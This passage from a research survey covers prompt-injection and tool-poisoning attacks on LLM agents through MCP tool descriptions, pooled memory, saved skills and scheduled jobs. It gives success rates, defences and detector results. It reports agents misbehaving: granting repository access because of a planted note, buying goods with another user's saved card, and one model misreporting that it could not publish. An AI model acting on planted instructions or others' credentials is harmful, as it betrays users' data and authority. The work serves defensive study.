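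Agents chose ToolHijacker's malicious tool almost as often as ContextLeak's, but it obtained much less of the tool list. Getting an agent to call a tool is therefore a partly separate problem from getting it to put its context into the tool's inputs, and a defence could try to prevent either.

### Other users, other models and Claude Code

The descriptions still worked on users who differed from the simulated ones. With new subjects and test tasks from a different source, agents chose the tool for 83% of users when the target was the request, 74% when it was the conversation, and 70% when it was the tool list.

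Jia and colleagues tuned the descriptions against agents running Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. On six other models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, the selection rate was between 56% and 85%. The match for the user's request stayed at 0.91 or more. The researchers suggest that stronger models may be more exposed because they follow a tool's stated requirements more carefully.

They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The malicious tool was among 20 tools and was designed to collect the earlier conversation. Claude Code chose it in 22 of 100 cases, and the match in those cases averaged 0.77. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. The test differed from the main experiment in the model, the host and the number of competing tools, so the drop from 89% can't be attributed to any one of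 them.

In the ContextLeak experiments, the agent usually called the malicious tool first and called no other tool, so no legitimate tool had returned any results yet. The attack could collect what the user had typed in earlier turns, but the experiments don't show it collecting an email that an agent like the travel assistant had just fetched. Jia and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Defences against ContextLeak

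Some defences train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Jia and colleagues tested three of them on Llama-3-8B. StruQ and SecAlign cut the selection rate from between 34% and 67% to 10% or less, while Meta-SecAlign made almost no difference. The researchers attribute the success of the first two mainly to damaged tool use, since the quality of the inputs that the model wrote for honest tools fell from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 and 2.57. But even without this training, the model chose the correct tool only 18% of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how the training would affect a capable model.

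Detectors did worse: four of them missed between 97% and 100% of 200 malicious descriptions, while wrongly flagging at most 2% of 200 legitimate ones. One of the four was a scanner made specifically for MCP. ContextLeak's descriptions contain what look like ordinary technical requirements, with no open command for a detector to find.

A host could instead inspect the inputs before it sends them. But a hotel tool needs some context, such as the dates and the city, so it is hard for the host to decide which parts are excessive.

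### Labelling text as trusted or untrusted

A developer could try to solve that problem by labelling each part of the prompt and stating what the model may share. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such labels. Its attack needs only a document that the agent reads during its work, not a malicious tool.

Five models each had to draft a product offer as a structured tool call. The prompt was one labelled string of text containing a trusted privacy policy, an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and usually an untrusted memo that described those details as required for compliance. The researchers wrote four versions of the policy, from no visible rule to a ban that explicitly overrode any memo, and six levels of pressure, from no memo to a claimed order from a compliance lead. They tried each of the 24 combinations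 once on each model, for 120 calls in total. They captured the proposed calls locally and ran no real tools, so no data was sent anywhere.

Of the 120 calls, 60 contained at least one of the four protected details, and those 60 contained 3.25 of them on average. When the prompt stated a restriction, 40 of 90 calls broke it. The stricter policies had very different effects on the two model families.

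| Policy in the prompt | Two DeepSeek models: calls that leaked | Three Claude models: calls that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No visible rule | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Share as little as possible | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not share these four details | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Same ban, placed above any memo | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

The overall rate fell from 67% to 27% as the policy became stricter, and all of the drop came from the DeepSeek models. A developer who tested the strictest policy only on those two models might have concluded that it was reliable.

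The experiment is too small to rank the models. Leak rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 10 of Haiku's 24 answers contained no usable tool call, and the researchers counted those as safe. Of its 14 usable answers, 5 leaked. Dong and colleagues also don't report results by level of pressure, so it is unclear how many leaks the memo caused. Some may have occurred just because the form had empty fields for age and income.

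The labels were words inside a single message, so the experiment didn't test the ranking of message types that models learn from training on an instruction hierarchy.

The DeepSeek models never mentioned making an exception to the policy in their 26 leaking answers, so monitoring only their explanations would have missed those leaks. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues checked whether private data affected answers without appearing in them. They varied the customer's income over 60 calls, and the product tier the models offered never changed.

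### Changing how the model uses other tools

In a poisoning attack like the one on WhatsApp, a legitimate tool does the damage. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to test this at scale. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned description. They placed the description in the model's system prompt alongside the server's real tools and recorded which tool call the model wrote.

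Across 20 model settings, the attacks' average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models hardly ever recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. The most effective method, with a 46.7% success rate, was to alter one input of a tool call that the user wanted anyway. For example, the travel assistant could send the itinerary as requested but to a different address. Wang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to notice this change because the call itself fits the request.

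They also found that attack text written for tool results almost never worked in a tool description. Invariant Labs found that wording from a tool description failed in a WhatsApp message. An agent's resistance to attacks in one position is therefore weak evidence that it will resist attacks in the other.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the harmful call, whether or not the call would have worked. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the tools in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They hid a secret in a file, connected each agent to an honest server and a malicious one, gave it a harmless task, and checked whether anything reached a server standing in for the attacker's. In July 2026 they tried 45 attacks on 18 models through 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and through a direct connection to the model. Of the 9,215 combinations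 that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks.

Their definition of success covers outcomes of very different severity. In 255 cases, or 2.8% of the total, the attacker's server received the secret. In another 487, it received a request without the secret. The remaining 1,371 were mostly calls to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and forwarded nothing. A real attacker's tool could have forwarded what it received, so 2.8% is a low estimate of how often these attacks could end in theft.

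### What the frameworks contribute

The 22.9% rate reflects some accidental protection from two frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all the frameworks and found none that deliberately checks tool descriptions. However, Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks before they reached the model. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing call. The plain connection, which uses no framework, had a rate of 25.3%. Eight frameworks fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, and smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, reached 34.4%.

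*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises this study as showing significant differences between models but not between frameworks. The differences between models were significant, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The differences between frameworks were insignificant only when averaged over all 18 models, with Pydantic AI, AG2 and smolagents left out. For a single model, switching among the remaining set-ups changed the rate by a median of 10.2 percentage points, and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The choice of framework may therefore still matter to a developer who has already chosen a model.

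The study provides less evidence about tools added while an agent is running. Attacks labelled "dynamic registration" succeeded in 8 of 209 cases, but no tool list changed during the test, and the malicious description only included a claim that the tool had just been added.

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a description scanner of the kind that security guides recommend. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions. Six of those nine only told the model to use a related tool instead. They sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, including the makers of LangChain and of the official MCP developer kit, and all five were rejected. LangChain's maintainers answered that their library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. The developer kit's maintainers said that the host should review tool calls.

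### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Study | What the attacker knows | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneh and colleagues | All rival tools and their usage | The model chooses the tool | 34–82% |
| Dai and colleagues | Public tools, not the target agent | The model chooses the tool over the one it imitates | 74–92% on new models |
| Jia and colleagues | The agent product, not its model or tools | The model chooses the tool, with copied context scored separately | 56–92%, and 22% in Claude Code |
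| Dong and colleagues | The task and the form's fields | A proposed call contains a protected detail | 44% where a rule forbade it |
| Wang and colleagues | The server's real tools | The model writes the harmful call | 36.5% on average |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | The names of real tools | The harmful call goes out, or the attacker's server hears from the agent | 22.9% |

The studies in the last two rows used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so their results don't show that poisoning became less effective between 2025 and 2026. Comparing the 22.9% with the 72.8% for o1-mini would be even more misleading, because the first is an average and the second is the result for the most vulnerable model. Shaikh and Montaruli say the nearest equivalent to the o1-mini figure in their data is the 49.7% for Nova Pro.

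The same attack can get very different results in different tests. In its creators' tests, ToolTweak raised a tool's share of calls to between 34% and 82%. All five tools in those tests could do the job, and the attacker could see the competing tools. In the ContextLeak comparison, ToolTweak's selection rate was about 20%. There, the tool had to compete with tools that the task required, and the attacker knew nothing about the users. A rival team had also adapted the attack to a goal it wasn't designed for.

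The age of the model also matters. In the July 2026 tests, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9% of the time against the later Sonnet 5. Wang and colleagues had found that larger models, and models that reason before answering, were often easier to attack. By 2026 this no longer held generally, because Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer and larger models did worse.

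None of these experiments had a user approve or refuse the tool calls. User approval would help more against some attacks than others. A ContextLeak call puts the user's conversation in the tool's inputs, where an attentive person could notice it if the host displayed the whole field, but a call to one of the imitation tools that Dai and colleagues describe looks entirely normal.

The lowest rates need careful interpretation because Shaikh and Montaruli used the same fixed attacks on every model. They based these attacks on published techniques and note that some models may have seen similar text in training. ContextLeak and the imitation tools, by contrast, use wording that the researchers tuned until it worked. Claude Fable 5's 0.4% measures its resistance to known attacks, since nobody in these studies tuned a description against it.

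## Experiments on accidental leakage between tasks and users

The attacks on tool descriptions all needed an author who wanted to mislead the model. An agent that keeps information between tasks can also fail when no one intends harm. At Asana, for example, a bug could show one customer's data to another. Cross-task leakage means that information from one task appears in or alters another task, for the same user or a different one, where it does not belong.

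Suppose a company gives Ana and Ben the same travel assistant, with one memory for both. If Ana's medical appointment appears in Ben's itinerary, the assistant has disclosed her private information. If Ana once asked it to ignore baggage fees when comparing fares, and it now ignores them for Ben too, her requirement has interfered with his task. If it books Ben's flight through Ana's airline account, it has misused her authority.

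### How pooled memory discloses other users' notes

Agents often store long-term memory as short notes. When a request arrives, a retriever ranks the notes by how well they match the request, and the host adds the best few to the context. If all users' notes are in one pool, the best match may belong to another user. For example, Ben's request for a quiet hotel in Lisbon may match a note about Ana's stay there better than anything in his own history.

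Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemLeak*, traced leaks between users to this step. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, report that the experiments used invented users and that any one of three ownership checks blocked the leak:

- The host divides the store by user, so the retriever searches only the requester's notes.
- The notes stay in one store, but each has an owner label, and the retriever leaves out those with the wrong label.
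- The retriever searches everything, and the host checks who owns each result before the model reads it.

All three checks act before the text reaches the model, so they don't depend on the model to withhold it. However, the host must know who owns each note, which is harder when a summary combines several people's notes. Lin and colleagues call for a separate check on such summaries that covers every note used to make them.

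Without these checks, exposure can be routine. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps whose 99 users have accounts that an agent can log in to and change. The study pooled 763 logins from the users' past sessions in one store of notes. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five best-matching notes included another user's login. Across 54 combinations of note wording, query, search method and number of notes, the rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only dividing the store by user removed the exposure.

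An ownership check must also cover every way an agent can fetch a note. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that sorts a customer's agents into groups called fleets. Under its rules, an agent needed trust level 2 to read another fleet's notes. But an agent with level 1 could fetch such a note if it had the note's identifier, because the code for direct requests checked only that the note belonged to the same customer. After a fix the next day, all 36 repeat attempts failed.

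Ownership checks can't help when all the notes belong to the same person. One of Ana's sessions might include a weekly appointment at a certain address, and another might show that the address is a cancer clinic. Neither session reveals her illness, but an assistant that reads both could infer it and mention it in a message to her colleagues. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests for this with 288 invented cases and six memory systems. It finds that what the notes reveal together depends more on how they connect than on which details they contain. A filter that checks each note separately would therefore be weak protection.

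Dividing one person's memories by area of life can reduce leakage between unrelated areas. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested seven models with the same memories, either together or divided. Fixed divisions reduced leakage in six models, and divisions that adapted to the content reduced it in all seven.

### When an agent uses someone else's login

A password in the wrong context is already a disclosure, but it does further damage if the agent logs in with it. So and colleagues therefore measured three events separately: exposure (*E*), in which another user's login enters the context; behaviour (*B*), in which the agent acts in that user's account; and a change of state (*S*), in which the account's contents change. The probability of harm is then

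Pr(*S*) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*B* | *E*) × Pr(*S* | *B*)

where Pr(*B* | *E*) is the probability that the agent acts in the account once it has the login, and Pr(*S* | *B*) is the probability that it changes something once it is in. The formula is exact in AppWorld because an agent can enter another user's account only with a login from its context, and only that user's own session can change the data the researchers audited. It also leaves out some harm, since reading a stranger's mail changes nothing.

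In the pooled store, exposure was high but agents rarely acted on it. DeepSeek's model used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only with the second wording, did so in none of 30 runs. A test that measured only retrieval would have missed this difference between exposure and use. *Securing the Agent* (2026), for example, counts a leak whenever one customer's search returns another's text. This measure is sensible for confidential documents, which the model may quote, but it doesn't show how often an agent will use another user's password.

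So and colleagues then built a stress test to find out what makes an agent act in another user's account. They replaced the requester's own login for one app with another user's valid login and varied only how that login was presented in the memory. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which each model acted in the other user's account.

| Wording in memory | DeepSeek | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
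|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login record, no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Same record, owner's name in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Same tagged record, with a warning that some sessions served other users | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Same note, owner named in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

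The last two rows differ only in the owner's name. Across these tasks and an earlier set, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The models weren't just matching the name to an email address, since naming the owner also cut misuse from 17 of 35 runs to none for both DeepSeek and Sonnet in a test where the usernames were phone numbers.

Telling agents to use a stored login only if it belonged to the requester was less effective than putting the owner's name beside the login. With this rule, misuse of the unlabelled record fell from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek but only from 31 to 25 for Sonnet. However, when memory contained only the requester's own logins, agents given the notes with names completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks than agents with no memory.

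The owner's name is also only text, and the model may accept it even when it is wrong. When the researchers wrongly named the requester as the owner in the session notes, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. For this reason, So and colleagues want the owner's name to come from an authenticated session. They treat this as a second layer of protection behind separate storage for each user.

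The stress test doesn't measure how often misuse happens in practice. When memory also held the requester's own login, misuse of the unlabelled record fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to 0 for Sonnet. People who have saved nothing for the app, such as a new colleague, would be most at risk. That situation was common in the pooled store, where every retrieved note belonged to someone else for 79.5% of the required apps.

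So and colleagues also tested the pooled-store design on simulated shop customers, in a system that requires authentication before the agent acts. The five best notes included another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, but the agent accessed another customer's data in one task, the same number as with no memory.

### One user's conventions in another's answers

An ownership check may not prevent interference between users who are supposed to share a memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents with shared memory, both running on GPT-4o. One, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital records by writing database code, and it reuses past questions and solutions. The researchers ran it on two collections of patient data, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other agent works in a simulated Slack workspace, where it sees the whole history of every user's requests.

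In one example, a user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. A later user asks the same question without the explanation, meaning the calendar year, and gets 2 instead of 0.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions by hand, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They paired each with up to three later tasks on related subjects and ran every pair three times. Let *M* be the shared memory before the first user's request and *M*⁺ the memory after it. *R* selects what the agent reads from memory for the later request *x*, and *f* is the agent's response. The experiment compares

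*f*(*x*, *R*(*M*, *x*)) with *f*(*x*, *R*(*M*⁺, *x*))

The researchers kept only later tasks that the agent completed correctly with *M*, so they could attribute a new error to the stored exchange. The table shows the percentage of later runs that the exchange changed.

| Data | Meaning of a term | Processing of results | Way of working | Overall | Overall after cleaning the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
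| MIMIC-III | 59.3 | 68.9 | 44.4 | 59.6 | 41 |
| eICU | 88.9 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 33 |
| Slack | 83.3 | 20.0 | 66.7 | 57.4 | 6 |

The researchers looked for pairs of tasks in which the later task was vulnerable to a convention from the earlier one, so these rates apply only to such pairs. In an ordinary office, most requests would be unrelated. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may be better at recognising that a convention applied only to the earlier task.

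For the last column, a model rewrote each exchange before the agent stored it, removing personal preferences and local definitions. If it couldn't do so safely, it stored nothing. This worked well on Slack, where the memory was only conversation, but less well for EHRAgent, whose memory also included program code. The rewriting could remove the sentence "round costs to the nearest whole number" but leave the rounding in the code, which the agent then copied for the next user.

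Ways of working were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program. Cleaning reduced their rate only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. Yang and colleagues suggest recording which user and task each item came from, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code.

Users would often have no sign that anything was wrong. On eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, whose database is more complicated, altered code was more likely to break, and 41% of failures produced no answer.

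### Switching between unfinished tasks

One person's tasks can also interfere with each other. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents on 200 programming tasks from 19 public Python projects. Each task arrived as a series of requests taken from the project's real bug reports and code reviews, with some additions by the researchers. The agent either received all the requests for a task in a row or also worked on four unfinished tasks from the same project in between. A typical session with switching had 22 requests and 15 changes of task.

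Every task had its own copy of the project's files, so work on one couldn't overwrite work on another. But all requests, actions and results went into one conversation. The researchers scored only the main task, using the same hidden tests in both versions.

All seven agents did worse when they switched tasks. The share of main tasks they completed fell by 11.5 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 6.0 points for GLM-5.3 to 15.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate without interruptions, 53.5%, which fell to 41.5% with them. In records of individual runs, the researchers found agents that confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had finished. One planned to collect changes from several tasks' files when it should have submitted only those for the main task.

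Chang and colleagues then added a context manager to OpenCode, which hosted two of the agents. A router selected the parts of the conversation relevant to the current task, and a second component kept a summary of each task's requirements and progress.

| Model and set-up | Completed without switching | Completed with switching |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, normal context | 46.5% | 31.5% |
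| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, router | 45.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, router and summaries | 46.0% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5.3, normal context | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GLM-5.3, router | 49.5% | 46.5% |
| GLM-5.3, router and summaries | 49.5% | 48.5% |

The recovery is good evidence that the shared conversation caused most of the loss for these two models, since the files and tests stayed the same. The conversation may have hurt performance because the other tasks' requirements misled the agents, or because the history became too long. A third version with equally long but irrelevant text would have helped distinguish the two explanations. Some runs may also have failed for lack of time, because each session allowed only three extensions after a timeout, however many requests it contained.

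The researchers chose the main tasks partly by how agents had performed in earlier runs, so the 11.5 points are not an estimate for everyday programming either. Chang and colleagues point to related work on office tasks in *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026). *CORPGEN* simulates companies staffed by AI "digital employees", interleaves tasks, and uses task isolation and structured memory to manage the tasks' competing contexts.

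### When a loss of quality becomes a security problem

Disclosure and misuse of authority violate permissions even when the agent's reply is good. Interference is harder to classify because it often only makes the agent perform worse. If Ben pays an unexpected baggage fee because the agent applied Ana's preference to him, the agent is unreliable but not necessarily insecure.

Altering a requirement becomes a security problem when the requirement was protecting something. Suppose Ana is a director whose bookings need no approval, and the assistant learns from her to skip the approval step. If it then skips the step for Ben, the company loses a control on spending. In a coding session, one task might call for turning off the login check in a test copy of a program. If the agent carries that instruction into a task on the live version, strangers can get in. An agent can also cause this kind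 of damage by forgetting a requirement, such as an early instruction to check uploaded files for malware.

*Switch-SWE* counts a task as failed whatever went wrong, so its results can't show how many of the failures would have weakened security. Yang and colleagues' results also mix nuisances with errors that could matter for security. One Slack user liked summaries to end with an action item, and the agent added one to another user's summary, which is a nuisance. In another case, a user preferred to leave out messages with links, and the agent miscounted a later user's data as a result. If that count were part of an audit, someone could escape notice.

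Interference also matters to security because if one user can change a colleague's results by accident, a dishonest user may be able to do it on purpose.

### What complete separation would cost

A company could prevent leakage between users by giving every task an empty memory and a new conversation, but it would lose the benefits of sharing. The next user at the hospital may need the same database query, and a programmer may want the agent to apply a lesson from one bug to another. Yang and colleagues say they don't aim to eliminate all transfer between users.

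Separation can also remove information that keeps an agent within the rules. In FinEvo-Bench, isolating scenes (the settings in which the agent works) raised scores by 1.09 to 4.17 points but added 0.02 to 0.12 compliance issues per task. This may be because some rules from one scene also applied in another, although the totals alone can't confirm it.

*Switch-SWE* contains weaker evidence in the same direction. The average loss was 8.1 points when the interrupting tasks changed files in the same folders as the main task, and 14.9 points when they changed files elsewhere. The agents may have learned something useful from working on nearby code. But the two groups had different main tasks, so the difference may have another cause.

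Chang and colleagues' context manager doesn't separate tasks completely. It keeps shared instructions and the history of related tasks visible, and if the router is less than 80% confident about which task a request belongs to, it keeps everything visible. That setting suits one programmer's tasks but would be a poor choice for tasks belonging to different customers, because a request that the router couldn't confidently assign to a task would expose all of them.

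So and colleagues tested a stricter filter, which used a model to guess who owned each note and kept only the requester's. It reduced misuse from 35 of 60 runs to none, but it left the memory empty in 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks because most of the retrieved notes belonged to other people. The model identified the owner of 69% of unnamed notes, but it identified none when the username was a phone number. A host can avoid this guessing by recording the owner when it writes the note.

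### Why tests with an empty memory miss these failures

Many tests of agents start each task with a clean memory so that one result doesn't affect the next, which makes the scores easier to compare. But every failure described here requires the agent to store something in one task and read it in another, so these tests can't detect them. In Yang and colleagues' notation, such a test runs only *f*(*x*, *R*(*M*, *x*)) with *M* empty, and never runs the version with *M*⁺.

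Testing agents without memory can hide many failures. In So and colleagues' experiments, no agent acted in another user's account in 500 runs without memory, but the same models did in at least 28 of 35 runs once the memory contained an unlabelled login. Yang and colleagues excluded later tasks that their agent got wrong without memory, so it would have got all the remaining ones right in a test that erased its memory.

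A test that keeps the agent's memory can still miss leakage if it checks only whether the agent finished the task. Three of So and colleagues' agents used another user's account in 29 runs that still passed AppWorld's official check. In one, a user asked for a pair of gift-wrapped earbuds. The agent logged in as someone else, ordered the earbuds for $230 with that person's saved card and sent them to that person's address. The run passed all nine official tests. The researchers found the misuse because they recorded which account each call used and compared the other person's account before and after the run.

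*Who Remembers What?* (2026) adds a similar check to existing tests. It takes tasks from seven established collections, keeps their scoring, adds several users, and separately measures what the memory retains and what it leaks. When an agent doesn't reveal a secret, *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* also checks whether the agent never received the clues or received them but didn't combine them, because in the second case a different question might still bring the secret out.

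## Experiments on attacks that carry over from one task to another

An agent that carries one user's conventions into another user's work can carry an attacker's instructions the same way. The attacker has to reach the agent only once, and the harm can come weeks later, in a task that seems to have nothing to do with the first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, treat earlier attacks on memories, saved skills and conversation histories as versions of one sequence. In the travel assistant, it might go like this:

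1. **Plant.** While searching the mailbox for the Lisbon registration, the assistant reads a newsletter with a hidden request to save a note about how to pay for hotels.
2. **Persist.** The assistant saves the note among the user's preferences, then books the Lisbon flight correctly.
3. **Trigger.** A month later the user asks for a hotel in Oslo. The host loads the note, and the assistant sends the deposit to the account named in it.

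In the researchers' notation, *s*ₜ is the persistent state at the start of task *t*, *h*ₜ is everything that happens during the task, and *f* is the process that updates the state, so *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ). *U*(*h*) is 1 if the attacker's goal is achieved during a task and 0 if it isn't. The attack succeeds when

*U*(*h*ₜ) = 0 and *U*(*h*ₜ₊ₖ) = 1

for some later task *t* + *k*. Nothing harmful happens in the Lisbon task, so a check of its outcome finds no problem. A filter that inspects what the agent reads from outside during the Oslo task finds nothing either, because the newsletter's text now comes from the user's own memory.

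### Conversation, memory and skills compared

Li and colleagues compared three places where planted text can persist: the conversation so far, a memory of short notes, and reusable skills, which are written procedures that an agent consults before a certain kind of job. They gave seven models 330 simulated tools, whose outputs were invented by another language model. The 1,896 test cases used three kinds of planted text. Some of it contained a complete instruction. Some left out details that only the user knew, so the agent had to ask for them later. The rest contained no lasting instruction but corrupted a saved fact, such as a product number.

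For comparison, each case also had a version in which the agent was meant to cause the harm within the same task. The table gives the average success rate across the seven models.

| Planted material | Same task | Conversation | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction with missing details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

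Across all cases, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time through skills, 40% through the conversation and 35% through memory, but 8% within a single task. A model's resistance to attacks within a single task did not reliably predict its resistance to attacks that carried over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 6.2% of complete instructions in the same task and 92.6% of those saved in a skill. GPT-5.4 never followed complete instructions that stayed in the conversation, but it followed about 35% of those saved in memory or skills.

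The wording of the attacks accounts for part of this difference. The same-task version demanded immediate action and secrecy, which a model can easily recognise as suspicious. The delayed version presented the harmful goal as an earlier user request that was still unfulfilled. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of less suspicious wording.

In one run, the agent had saved a planted note in a skill for finding locations. When the user later asked for coffee shops, the agent first asked for the identifier of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. The user supplied accurate details, and the agent gave the collaborator access to the repository before returning the list the user wanted. The user had never asked it to grant anyone access. In another run, a user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop, and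 the agent deleted a different product because the attacker had changed the saved number. A confirmation dialog would have shown the action the user expected, with only the number wrong.

The rates are approximate because the scoring had errors. Two people independently checked 100 of the rules that decided whether an attack had succeeded, and both judged the same nine incorrect.

### Why skills were the most vulnerable

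The agents saved complete instructions to skills about as often as to memory (81% of runs and 84%), but the two differed in how often the saved content then caused harm. With false facts, 29.6% of runs ended with something written to memory but no harm done, compared with 6.9% for skills.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the role of skills as procedural guidance. A model uses its memory for facts and preferences, but it opens a skill to find out what to do next, so a skill is where instructions normally appear. Lin and colleagues similarly write that when an agent condenses its experience into general lessons, a poisoned entry that becomes a lesson may gain priority in retrieval and seem more authoritative.

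The test set-up also made agents likely to see the planted text. Before using a tool, agents were told to read the general skill for that category of tools, then the skill for the particular tool. The attacks with instructions put their text in the general skill. The agents were also told to review their whole memory at the start of every request, whereas many real agents load only the few notes that best match the request.

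Skills were not the weakest point for every model. Llama 3.3 70B followed none of the complete instructions in skills but 42% of those in the conversation. The ranking also depends on how long the test runs. When the researchers put up to 18 harmless requests between planting a false fact and using it, Qwen3.5-Plus's error rate fell from 63% to 41% for facts in the conversation but only from 69% to 63% for facts in skills. They also checked whether planted instructions that had not yet worked would take effect in a new session. Among the instructions Qwen3.5-Plus had saved, the share that worked rose from 41% to 86% for memory and from 27% to 29% for skills. A test that stops at the first opportunity can therefore make memory look safer than it is.

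Li and colleagues repeated the attack in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working file, database and web tools in isolated workspaces. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, so the weakness isn't caused by simulated tools.

### Scoring the planting and the trigger separately

A single success rate hides where an attack failed. The agent may have refused to save the planted text, or it may have saved the text and later ignored it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, built a benchmark called CarryoverBench that scores the two stages separately:

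Pr(success) = Pr(plant) × Pr(trigger | plant)

GLM-5, for example, saved 25.0% of the attacks aimed at its memory and later carried out 44.4% of those, so 11.1% succeeded overall. Lin and colleagues warn against treating a conditional rate like the 44.4% as the success rate of a whole attack.

The benchmark also covers scheduled tasks, which need no later request from the user. Its main test agent, Nanobot, keeps a file of recurring jobs. By default, a timer prompts the agent every 30 minutes to read the file and run any jobs that are due. An attacker who gets one entry into that file can make the agent act repeatedly.

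CarryoverBench has 101 attacks in 12 everyday settings, such as banking, email and travel booking. Of the attacks, 35 act immediately, 30 target the schedule and 36 target memory. The attacker can place text in an email, web page or document but has no access to the agent's files and no further contact after the first session. Xu and colleagues then ran five follow-up rounds, each with a new conversation and the same stored files. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model saved and the range across rounds of the percentage that it carried out.

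| Model | Schedule: saved | Schedule: carried out per round | Memory: saved | Memory: carried out per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 0–3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7–22.2 |
| GLM-5 | 40.0 | 33.3–36.7 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 50.0–56.7 | 47.2 | 30.6–36.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 70.0–76.7 | 66.7 | 38.9–47.2 |

The two most resistant models did well mainly because they seldom saved the planted text. GPT-5.4 saved 4 of the 66 delayed attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 11. Both models later carried out every saved attack at least once. These counts are too small to estimate the trigger rate precisely, and both companies have since released several more models.

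GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 responded differently to one attack. An email that seemed to come from a colleague asked the assistant to restore a lost schedule entry, which would add an outside link to a weekly status report. GLM-5 added the entry and sent the report with the link the next time the timer started it. GPT-5.4 listed the email for the user's attention and explained that it would not set up an automatic job based on an email.

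GLM-5 had a lower trigger rate for memory, but in one case it also failed to do the user's task. It had saved a note to copy every social media post to an outside address. In the next session, it neither sent the copies nor published the posts, and it told the user that it couldn't publish, although it had published two posts in the previous session. It never identified the note as an attack. Xu and colleagues believe the unfamiliar address made it hesitate.

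### How much the later task resembled the first

The attacks in the table hardly weakened over five rounds, but there was little to weaken them, since the stored files and the prompt stayed the same in every round. Some attacks did weaken on a second host, Hermes. The success rate of the memory attacks that Qwen3 had saved there fell from 67% in the first round to 33% in the fifth, because the agent found its own earlier output and treated the job as already done.

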